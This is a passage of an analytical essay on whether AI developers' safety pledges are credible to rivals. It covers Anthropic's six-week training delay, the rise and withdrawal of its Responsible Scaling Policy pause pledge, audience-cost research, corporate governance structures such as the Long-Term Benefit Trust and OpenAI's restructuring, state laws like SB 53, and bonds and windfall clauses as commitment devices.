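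Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial". If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, the delay would be half its lead. But ABC News reports that the evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company working twice as fast for the rest of the year would still get about 1.8 times as far as it did the year before. Progress didn't stop, which is why Lifland put the real delay to dangerous capabilities at only a few days.

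Amodei proposed that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it thinks everyone should accept. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears both a race and being overtaken. The difference gives a rival some idea of how much longer Anthropic might wait if its rivals waited too.

Investors didn't treat any of this as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9% that day. If announcing a delay makes a company more valuable, an opportunist has a good reason to announce one. But a single day's price is poor evidence that it does. Nolan notes that rumors of a major Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and buyers may have been reacting to those. The company also still loses six weeks, even if its share price rises.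 It would be more revealing to know whether Anthropic would have made the same announcement if it had expected the shares to fall.

Anthropic's decision in January will provide some evidence of how it will act later. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension would be more convincing than the original six-week delay, particularly if a competitor had released a stronger model in the meantime. If training resumes on schedule, outsiders won't know whether the safety work succeeded or the company had planned to resume in January regardless.

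### When restraint comes cheap

A developer that is behind has less to lose by holding back. Suppose Alder trails Birch, and racing alone would win it a market worth only 3.5 instead of 5. With *h* = 1, an opportunist in Alder's position gets 2.5 by racing and 3 from joint restraint, so it prefers joint restraint even without a promise. Once it catches up and the market is again worth 5 to it, it gets 1 more by racing than from joint restraint. Years of restraint by a company that is behind are therefore poor evidence of how it will act once it leads.

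This objection partly applies to Anthropic's early record. Perrigo described it as the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the companies building frontier models, and its apparent reluctance to lead the field faded at about the time it became able to lead. The objection applies less to the delay of November 2026, because Karpf, a critic of the company, had written two months earlier that Anthropic was winning. But a company with a long enough lead can hold back without losing much, so a harder test is whether it continues to do so after a competitor has caught up. None of the acts described here has clearly met that test.

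The other complaint is that safety is profitable. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was that safer technology would make more money. If he is right, an opportunist would make the same bet, so a rival can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from it. In February 2026, however, Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things even harder (Fortune, 2026).

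Both men can be right, because a bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data but won't pay for idle chips or for researchers who wait two weeks before using a new tool. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar distinction about Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

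Birch can count on Alder to keep up the precautions that customers pay for, whatever Alder's motives, as long as those customers keep paying. Birch can learn more about Alder's motives from a halted training run because the halt earns Alder nothing, but for the same reason Alder will be under pressure to resume the run. Before Birch halts a run of its own, it will want to know what Alder would lose by resuming.

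## Public promises and the price of breaking them

A developer will keep a promise to halt a training run if the chance of getting caught breaking it, *q*, times the resulting loss, *L*, is at least as large as the gain from cheating. When the promise is public, much of *L* is an *audience cost*, which is what the developer loses with staff, customers, investors, regulators or the public by breaking its word.

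### Leaders who back down

The idea comes from the study of war. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any time. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is punishment by the leader's own public, such as being voted out of office. This cost grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

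People punish a leader for making an empty threat as well as for the defeat itself. Suppose a president would lose 3 points of approval by giving up an island, but 10 points if she had first sworn on television to defend it. The audience cost is the difference, 7 points. Her adversary can estimate it in advance, because it heard the speech and knows when she faces reelection. Leaders who aren't willing to fight will hesitate to make such a speech, so making one is some evidence that a leader is willing. The speech can also give a leader who would otherwise have conceded a reason to fight.

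The same subtraction applies to Alder. If it resumes a dangerous training run, some people will be angry whether or not it had promised to stop. That anger is already part of Alder's payoff from racing, so *L* includes only what the broken promise adds.

### Experiments on broken promises

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested the idea with survey experiments in which a foreign country invades its neighbor. Some respondents read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to intervene and then didn't. The troops stayed home in both versions, but support for the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Asked why they disapproved, 72% said the president had said one thing and done another. The loss of support was larger if the president had escalated further before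 backing down.

A pledge to pause is a promise not to act, so a later experiment is more relevant. In *Backing Out or Backing In* (2014), Levy, McKoy and colleagues gave 2,226 Americans a similar story in which the president broke either a promise to act or a promise not to act. Some also read that the president had received new information showing that the change of course was in the national interest, and that military experts agreed.

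| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | |
| "We will intervene" | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| "We will intervene" | Sent troops | 53% | |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Breaking a promise to stay out lowered the president's approval by 12 percentage points, from 53% to 41%. When the president broke the promise because of new information, the drop was only 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A president who dropped a threat because of new information was more popular than one who had never made the threat.

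This weakens a pause pledge, because a developer that wants to resume training can nearly always cite something new, such as a reassuring test or a competitor's release. Suppose Alder would lose 2 by breaking its promise without an excuse, and an excuse shrinks that loss in the same proportion as in the experiment. *L* then falls to about 0.33, so an opportunist that stood to gain 1 would break the promise even if it were certain to be caught. Approval of a hypothetical president is a poor measure of a company's losses, so the direction of the effect matters more here than its size.

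Levy and his co-authors suggest, but did not test, one reason why respondents punished the broken promise less than the broken threat. Respondents may have taken "we will stay out" to mean "we will stay out for now", whereas the threat named the event that would trigger it. If they are right, people will find it easier to punish a developer for breaking a promise to wait for a particular test score than for breaking a promise to wait for "more evidence of alignment".

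For a public promise to be credible to a rival, the rival also has to expect that the developer would be punished for breaking it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) presented 1,404 Americans with a scenario in which a foreign leader wanted a US base closed. If the leader threatened force and then did nothing, the share of respondents who thought his own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made no threat. Before learning how the crisis ended, respondents were also more likely to expect an attack if he had threatened one.

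The respondents made no significant distinction between an elected leader and a dictator. Takei and colleagues conclude that dictators can tie their hands too. But the respondents were asked only whether people would disapprove, and disapproval does little to constrain a leader when nobody can act on it. A rival that took expected disapproval as a constraint would put too much faith in a company whose critics have no power over it.

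### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

Evidence from real crises supports the theory of audience costs much less than survey evidence does. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats that clearly committed them to act. They warned of "grave consequences" without specifying what or when, so they could later say the threat hadn't covered what happened.

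Audiences also cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to fight. People cared about their country's honor whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian governments didn't think about Western voters as the theory requires. A leader could also say that circumstances had changed. The Reagan administration, for example, backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending fighter aircraft there.

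Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid making threats they would be severely punished for dropping, so the largest audience costs never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes back down, and that historians can check what happened to those leaders. They suspect that surveys exaggerate the punishment because respondents have just read about the threat, while real voters may hardly have noticed it.

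The cases studied are threats made during a crisis, not promises made years ahead, so the findings apply to AI companies only by analogy. The analogy is close for vague promises. A developer that wants to stay flexible will word its promise loosely, and a rival should give that promise less weight from the start.

### Who could punish an AI company

A president answers to voters. A company answers to several audiences, which see different things and want different things.

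| Audience | What it can see | What it can do | How a broken pause affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Training runs, test results, internal arguments | Resign, speak out, join a competitor | Betrays those who joined because of the promise, but may make their shares worth more |
| Customers | Products and prices | Switch supplier | Brings a better model sooner |
| Investors | Accounts and managers' briefings | Sell shares, refuse new money | Usually raises expected profits |
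| Regulators and legislators | Company reports, evidence from investigations | Investigate, fine, write stricter rules | Adds to a danger they are responsible for |
| The public | News and leaks | Boycott, campaign, vote | Adds to a danger it has to live with |

Customers and investors have the most money to withhold if Alder resumes training early, but they have the least reason to do so, because customers get a better product and investors a more valuable company. They would add to *L* mainly if they took the broken promise as a sign that Alder might also break its promises to them, such as a promise to keep their data private. Regulators and the public have more reason to object, but they usually find out late.

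That leaves the staff, who can see the training run, may have taken the job because of the promise, and are hard to replace. They account for much of *q* as well as *L*, because outsiders depend on them to reveal a breach. But many also own shares, and those who care most about safety may leave first, so the developer would lose less from the next breach.

OpenAI lost two senior safety researchers after it reportedly broke a public promise. In July 2023 it promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and he soon joined Anthropic. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Investors didn't seem to mind, and that October they valued OpenAI at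 $157 billion, up from about $86 billion early in the year.

### How often AI companies keep their word

The broadest check on whether AI companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. It covers the commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as outside testing, security and reporting of dangerous capabilities, and scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

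These scores count silence the same as a broken promise, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit. A rival can hardly tell the two apart anyway. The spread of scores is more useful to a rival than the average, because it shows that signing the same document doesn't reliably predict what a company will do.

Getting caught breaking a promise doesn't always hurt a developer. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was honoring its commitments, and kept selling the model.

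### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Most of those promises were about tests and disclosures, which cost a company little. Anthropic made a much more expensive promise in September 2023, when it became the first developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Each level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell short of what its models required.

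The details made the promise harder to evade. Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and whenever the effective computing power used for a model grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it. If a model passed a threshold during training, the company would lock down its weights, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that it would not excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that competitors' models were just as dangerous. It made an exception for extreme emergencies.

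Anthropic drew attention to the pledge. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps its most notable aspect. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

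Many people took this literally. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. When he pressed them about a vaguer assurance that Anthropic wouldn't push AI capabilities forward, they offered the RSP as the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

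Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He expected companies to work harder on safeguards because missing a standard they had published would be embarrassing, and he hoped governments would then turn those standards into law.

The embarrassment seems to have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model fell short of the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters to block dangerous requests, and the filters required cooperation from departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes they wouldn't have become as robust without something like the RSP. He recalls that when colleagues proposed loosening a safeguard, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the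 change in its next public report. This is an example of an audience cost, though keeping a safeguard is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a training run.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omitted the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and by the time they ended, stronger models were available. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently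 not possible".

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hadn't happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, made the same argument. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

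A careful company can reason this way. In the assurance game with *h* = 3 and *m* = 1, if Birch races, a careful Alder gets −3 by keeping its promise and −2 by breaking it. The opportunist in the earlier example also stood to gain 1 by racing, but against a rival that was holding back. So Anthropic's withdrawal of an unconditional pledge shows that a rival couldn't count on even a careful company to keep such a pledge, but it doesn't show which type Anthropic is.

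Karnofsky added that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the requirements in time without a pause that might last for years. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore be calling for such a pause, which gave them a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. In terms of the formula, a company can raise *L* by attaching severe consequences to a finding, but *q* falls if its staff then become reluctant to make that finding.

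He also thought that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. If so, the pledge couldn't have slowed those companies even if they had believed it.

Habryka objected that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever its leaders dislike the result. He argued that if the pledge had always depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have said so. Other critics had expected the company to adjust the safeguards but keep its commitment to pause, and said that people had chosen careers because of that commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Private assurances are easier to abandon than the published text because they leave an audience little to quote.

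Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also faulted Anthropic for letting people think the pledge was binding when, since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

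On reflection they became more positive. They thought dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the footnote, which would have tempted Anthropic to play down the extra risk from its own models. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, promised regular reports on the risks of its models, and published a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals it would grade itself on. But they worried that other companies would copy the retreat and not the new disclosures.

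The Roadmap also relies on embarrassment, but its goals are easier to meet. Anthropic describes them as ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". By April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them, including one to launch some ambitious research projects on security. A company can build a record of kept promises by meeting such goals, but a rival learns little from that record about whether the company would keep a promise that went against its interests.

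### What the reversal cost

Anthropic's visible losses in 2026 were small, which is some evidence that audiences do not punish broken promises heavily. Anthropic has published no figures on how many employees left or candidates turned it down because of the change. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew a lot of attention, but it came more than six months after the change, and he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing. Customers and investors seem to have stayed, judging by the profits that Karpf noted and the share offering in November.

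The reversal may still have hurt Anthropic, because other changes around the same time could have hidden the damage. That week, Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon over its limits on military uses of Claude. The fight lost it government business and won it admirers who may never have heard of the RSP. In the following months it released much stronger models, which would have attracted customers and investors anyway. Staff who disliked the reversal may have stayed for the work or for their shares. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had kept the pledge. Snyder and Borghard warn of the same difficulty with presidents, whose popularity can rise after an empty threat because the economy improved.

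The clearest loss was in trust. Williams and Freund reported that some people had become less confident in Anthropic's commitments. The two were less troubled themselves, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. This suggests a limit on *L*, since a company can't lose much credibility with people who had already discounted its promise.

Lost trust hurts a company when it next needs to be believed. Suppose Birch will hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that Alder will be careful. It was 60% sure before Alder dropped an earlier pledge, but is only 40% sure afterwards. Alder's next promise then fails to persuade Birch, and a careful Alder loses 5, the difference between joint restraint and a race. If Alder thought there was a 30% chance that it would ever need such a promise, its expected loss from dropping the pledge was 1.5. That would outweigh a temptation of 1,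 but not one of 3. If Alder believes its rivals will race whatever it promises, as Karnofsky believed of some of Anthropic's rivals, it won't count this loss at all.

Anthropic's choices roughly indicate how much its leaders expected to lose by breaking a public promise. They withdrew the pledge when they foresaw a pause that might last for years, so they must have expected to lose less by withdrawing it than by keeping it. They met the ASL-3 requirements, at what the company called reasonable cost, which suggests they expected to lose more by breaking that commitment than by keeping it. This second inference is weaker, because Anthropic might have wanted the ASL-3 filters anyway, to protect its reputation and its customers.

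This applies only to a promise that a company withdraws openly. Anthropic didn't secretly train a model that its policy prohibited. A company caught doing so might lose far more, especially if its own employees exposed it. Birch can therefore rely more on Alder's promise for next month than on the same promise for next year. Alder has little time to amend its policy during a training run without drawing attention, but it can revise the policy several times over a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

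Everyone could see Anthropic withdraw its pledge, so *q*, the probability of detection, was as high as it can be. The pledge failed because *L*, the loss from breaking it, was too small and because Anthropic was free to change its own promise.

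## Charters, trusts and laws that limit later choices

Anthropic did not need anyone else's permission to drop its pause pledge. A developer that wants rivals to rely on its promises for longer can give up some of that freedom through a *commitment device*, an arrangement that removes one of its later options or penalizes it for choosing that option.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, and may mean it, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a crime, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then expose him if he talks, so it is safe to let him go.

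The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may refuse to build a specialized factory for one customer unless the customer puts up a *hostage*, something it will lose if it cancels its orders. A good hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it but little to the side that holds it, which would otherwise be tempted to find an excuse to keep it. A copy of Alder's best model would be a poor hostage to give Birch, because the model would be valuable to Birch too.

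Birch can test any commitment device by asking who can undo it, how fast, what they would lose by doing so, and whether Birch would see it happen. A pause doesn't bind Alder if its chief executive can cancel it overnight, in secret and without losing anything.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. It describes two reasons a promise may not last. The people in charge or their aims may change, and the technology may make breaking the promise far more rewarding. Charters and trusts mainly address the first problem.

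### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both *public benefit corporations*, companies that name a public purpose in their charters alongside profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its November share offering, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects.

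This status makes pausing easier by protecting directors from investors who might otherwise sue them for giving up profits, but it doesn't make racing harder. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its governance, acknowledges that the status doesn't make directors answerable to the public. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest, and Delaware law protects almost any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it. It would probably protect a board that raced because it feared a less careful rival.

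The status is also fairly easy to drop. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop it if its board and a simple majority of its voting stock approve, unless its charter requires more. A rival would at least find out, because charters are public documents.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that its directors would answer to someone other than investors. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect and remove four of its seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

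The trustees exercise their power almost entirely through those directors. The prospectus gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), however, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. If the trustees thought a training run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

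A rival would therefore want to know who the trustees are. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Only the chair, Neil Shah, remains from that group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Shah's colleagues were a national security expert, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and that one seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

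The share offering gave Anthropic's seven founders a single, jointly held share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and lets them elect the other three directors. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders also have a way to contest one of the Trust's four seats. The board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one "designated" seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. If the Trust wanted a pause and the founders didn't, each side could be sure of three seats, and employees could decide who filled the seventh.

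The rules for undoing the Trust itself are harder to find. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees could agree to changes with either the board or the stockholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the Trust gained power. Under an older charter, one of two alternative routes required 75% of voting power, rising to 85% in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

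Those figures may no longer apply. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written a few weeks before the offering, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) found no way in the current charter for stockholders to override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. If the 85% rule survives and counts the founders' new votes, nobody can dismantle the Trust without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes to do so.

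Birch therefore can't read the most important rule, but it would probably learn of the result, because Anthropic is a listed company and must report changes to its board or charter within four business days.

The structure protects against a takeover by impatient investors better than it restrains Anthropic's own leaders. The founders' share gives them control of every general vote, so it offers little reassurance to a rival worried that the founders themselves will speed up. Once that share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider who won every contest would need two annual elections to replace a majority of the board, even if the Trust had also disappeared.

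### OpenAI's board, before and after 2025

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its undisputed legal power to fire Sam Altman. Four days later he was returning, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and investor pressure. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the directors risked losing almost all of the company's staff.

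The board had fired Altman over a lack of candor, not to stop a training run, and it gave the staff little explanation. Employees might react differently to a pause they thought necessary. But the episode shows that a board can lose a dispute even with its formal powers unchanged, if employees who can quit disagree with it. At Anthropic, the vote on the designated director gives employees a formal say in such a dispute.

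In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, along with about 26% of its shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, could have challenged the conversion. OpenAI won their consent by accepting conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
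- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can order safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The first condition is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the public's interests against stockholders' interests. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people run the company and supervise it. The directors also have some room to decide what counts as a safety question. The conditions expressly mention halting a release but not halting a training run, which is the kind of restraint outsiders find hardest to see.

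OpenAI does better on who can undo the arrangement, because it needs the consent of two elected attorneys general who gain nothing from its products. They could still agree to relax it. One scholar told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a share offering at a good price. So Birch can rely on the conditions only as far as it trusts the attorneys general to refuse.

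### Who can rewrite the RSP

Anthropic's safety policy is much easier to change than its corporate structure. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust has no veto, although it could replace directors who ignored its advice. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so a rival would see a change immediately but might get no warning.

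Some revisions tighten the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic had also promised to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but in July it reduced this to at least 200 employees. It wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but the change also means fewer people could notice a breach.

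Anthropic has also loosened a standard just before having to meet it. On May 14, 2025, eight days before putting its ASL-3 security measures into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats those measures had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the risk from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected it. That may be right, but a rival that had relied on the older standard would have had eight days' notice that Anthropic wasn't going to meet it.

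The policy does give the Trust a veto over some other decisions. The Trust must approve the outside reviewers Anthropic chooses for its Risk Reports. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, so that its own would add little risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. A company in a race is likely to make this argument. But the board can remove these vetoes in the same way as any other part of the policy.

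### When a framework becomes law

Schelling observed that a company benefits when it can be sued, because others can then rely on its promises. Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment, but state laws now let a government take it to court.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must explain in it how they set danger thresholds, which safeguards they use, how they protect model weights, and how they manage risks from models they use internally.

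California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

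New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It closely follows SB 53, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the part companies could not have rewritten themselves, and the governor's amendments removed it.

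Under both laws, the developer writes its own standard. Suppose Alder's framework requires it to stop training any model that scores above 70 on a test of hacking ability, and its newest model scores 75. Alder would break the law if it kept training, unless it first raised the limit to 80. SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so Birch might not hear of the change for a month. In this respect, SB 53 is weaker than Anthropic's own rule.

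The law also may not cover a company's best-known promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to meet its legal duties. California may therefore be unable to enforce a commitment that appears only in the RSP, although falsely claiming to honor it could still be illegal.

The fines are small. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. In the condition *qL* ≥ temptation, such a fine adds almost nothing to *L* directly. The laws probably do more to raise *q*, because they require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and make lying riskier. A lawsuit by the state could also make a breach more embarrassing.

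### Bonds and the windfall clause

A developer could raise *L* much further by putting up its own money. Suppose Alder would gain 1 by secretly resuming a training run, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and would lose only 0.5 in reputation if caught. It could deposit a *bond* of 1.5 with an independent holder, who returns the money when the pause ends. Alder would then lose 2 if caught, just enough to deter it. A developer that keeps its word gets the bond back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime, unlike one that deletes a finished model.

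The bond would be large but not impossible to fund. If the temptation to break the commitment were worth $10 billion and the other figures grew in proportion, the bond would have to be $15 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its offering, by Mowshowitz's account, though it had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI posted such a bond to back its pauses in 2026.

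Williamson's warning about hostages applies to the choice of who receives a forfeited bond. If Birch received the money, it would have a reason to allege a breach on thin evidence, so a charity that neither company controls would be a better choice. Outside auditors should decide whether Alder broke its word.

Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could produce so much growth that sums that are enormous today would later seem trivial. A bond of a fixed amount could therefore stop working just when the temptation to break the commitment is greatest. Alder could partly solve this by pledging shares instead of cash, because a breach that made the company more valuable would also make the forfeit larger.

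Under the *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. This changes the prize for winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team can win by cutting its safety.

In the earlier example from that model, Alder led by 0.3, enmity was 1, and Alder could afford a safety level of only 0.3 before Birch would overtake it. Now suppose both companies sign a windfall clause, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever donates it. Birch gets something of value even if Alder wins, so it has less reason to cut its safety to get ahead. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize, the model multiplies enmity by

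(1 − τ) / (1 − 0.2τ).

Alder's safety level is its lead divided by the new enmity, capped at 1. With τ at 50%, enmity falls to about 0.56 and Alder's safety rises to 0.54.

| Share of the prize donated | Alder's safety | Risk of disaster | Alder's payoff | Birch's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 1 | 0% | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Alder does better by promising to give away three quarters of the prize, because without the clause it has a 70% chance of getting nothing. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous.

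In their design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. But the same payoffs suggest that a promise by Alder alone would help. If Alder pledged 75% and Birch pledged nothing, Birch would get 0.6 times Alder's safety level by letting Alder win, or Alder's safety level minus 0.3 by overtaking. Alder could then raise its safety level to 0.75 before Birch would prefer to overtake.

This depends on Birch believing that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues found that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, and in the example Alder still prefers the clause when it knows that it leads. But once Alder has won safely, it would rather keep the money. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

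Handing over shares before the race ends is more credible, because the winner then has less to withhold. OpenAI's Foundation already owns its 26%. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, although the fund is Anthropic's own. In the example, the risk would fall only from 70% to 69% if Alder and Birch each gave away 5%, and to about 62% if each gave away 26%. Transfers of this size may do a lot of good as charity, but most of the incentive to race would remain.

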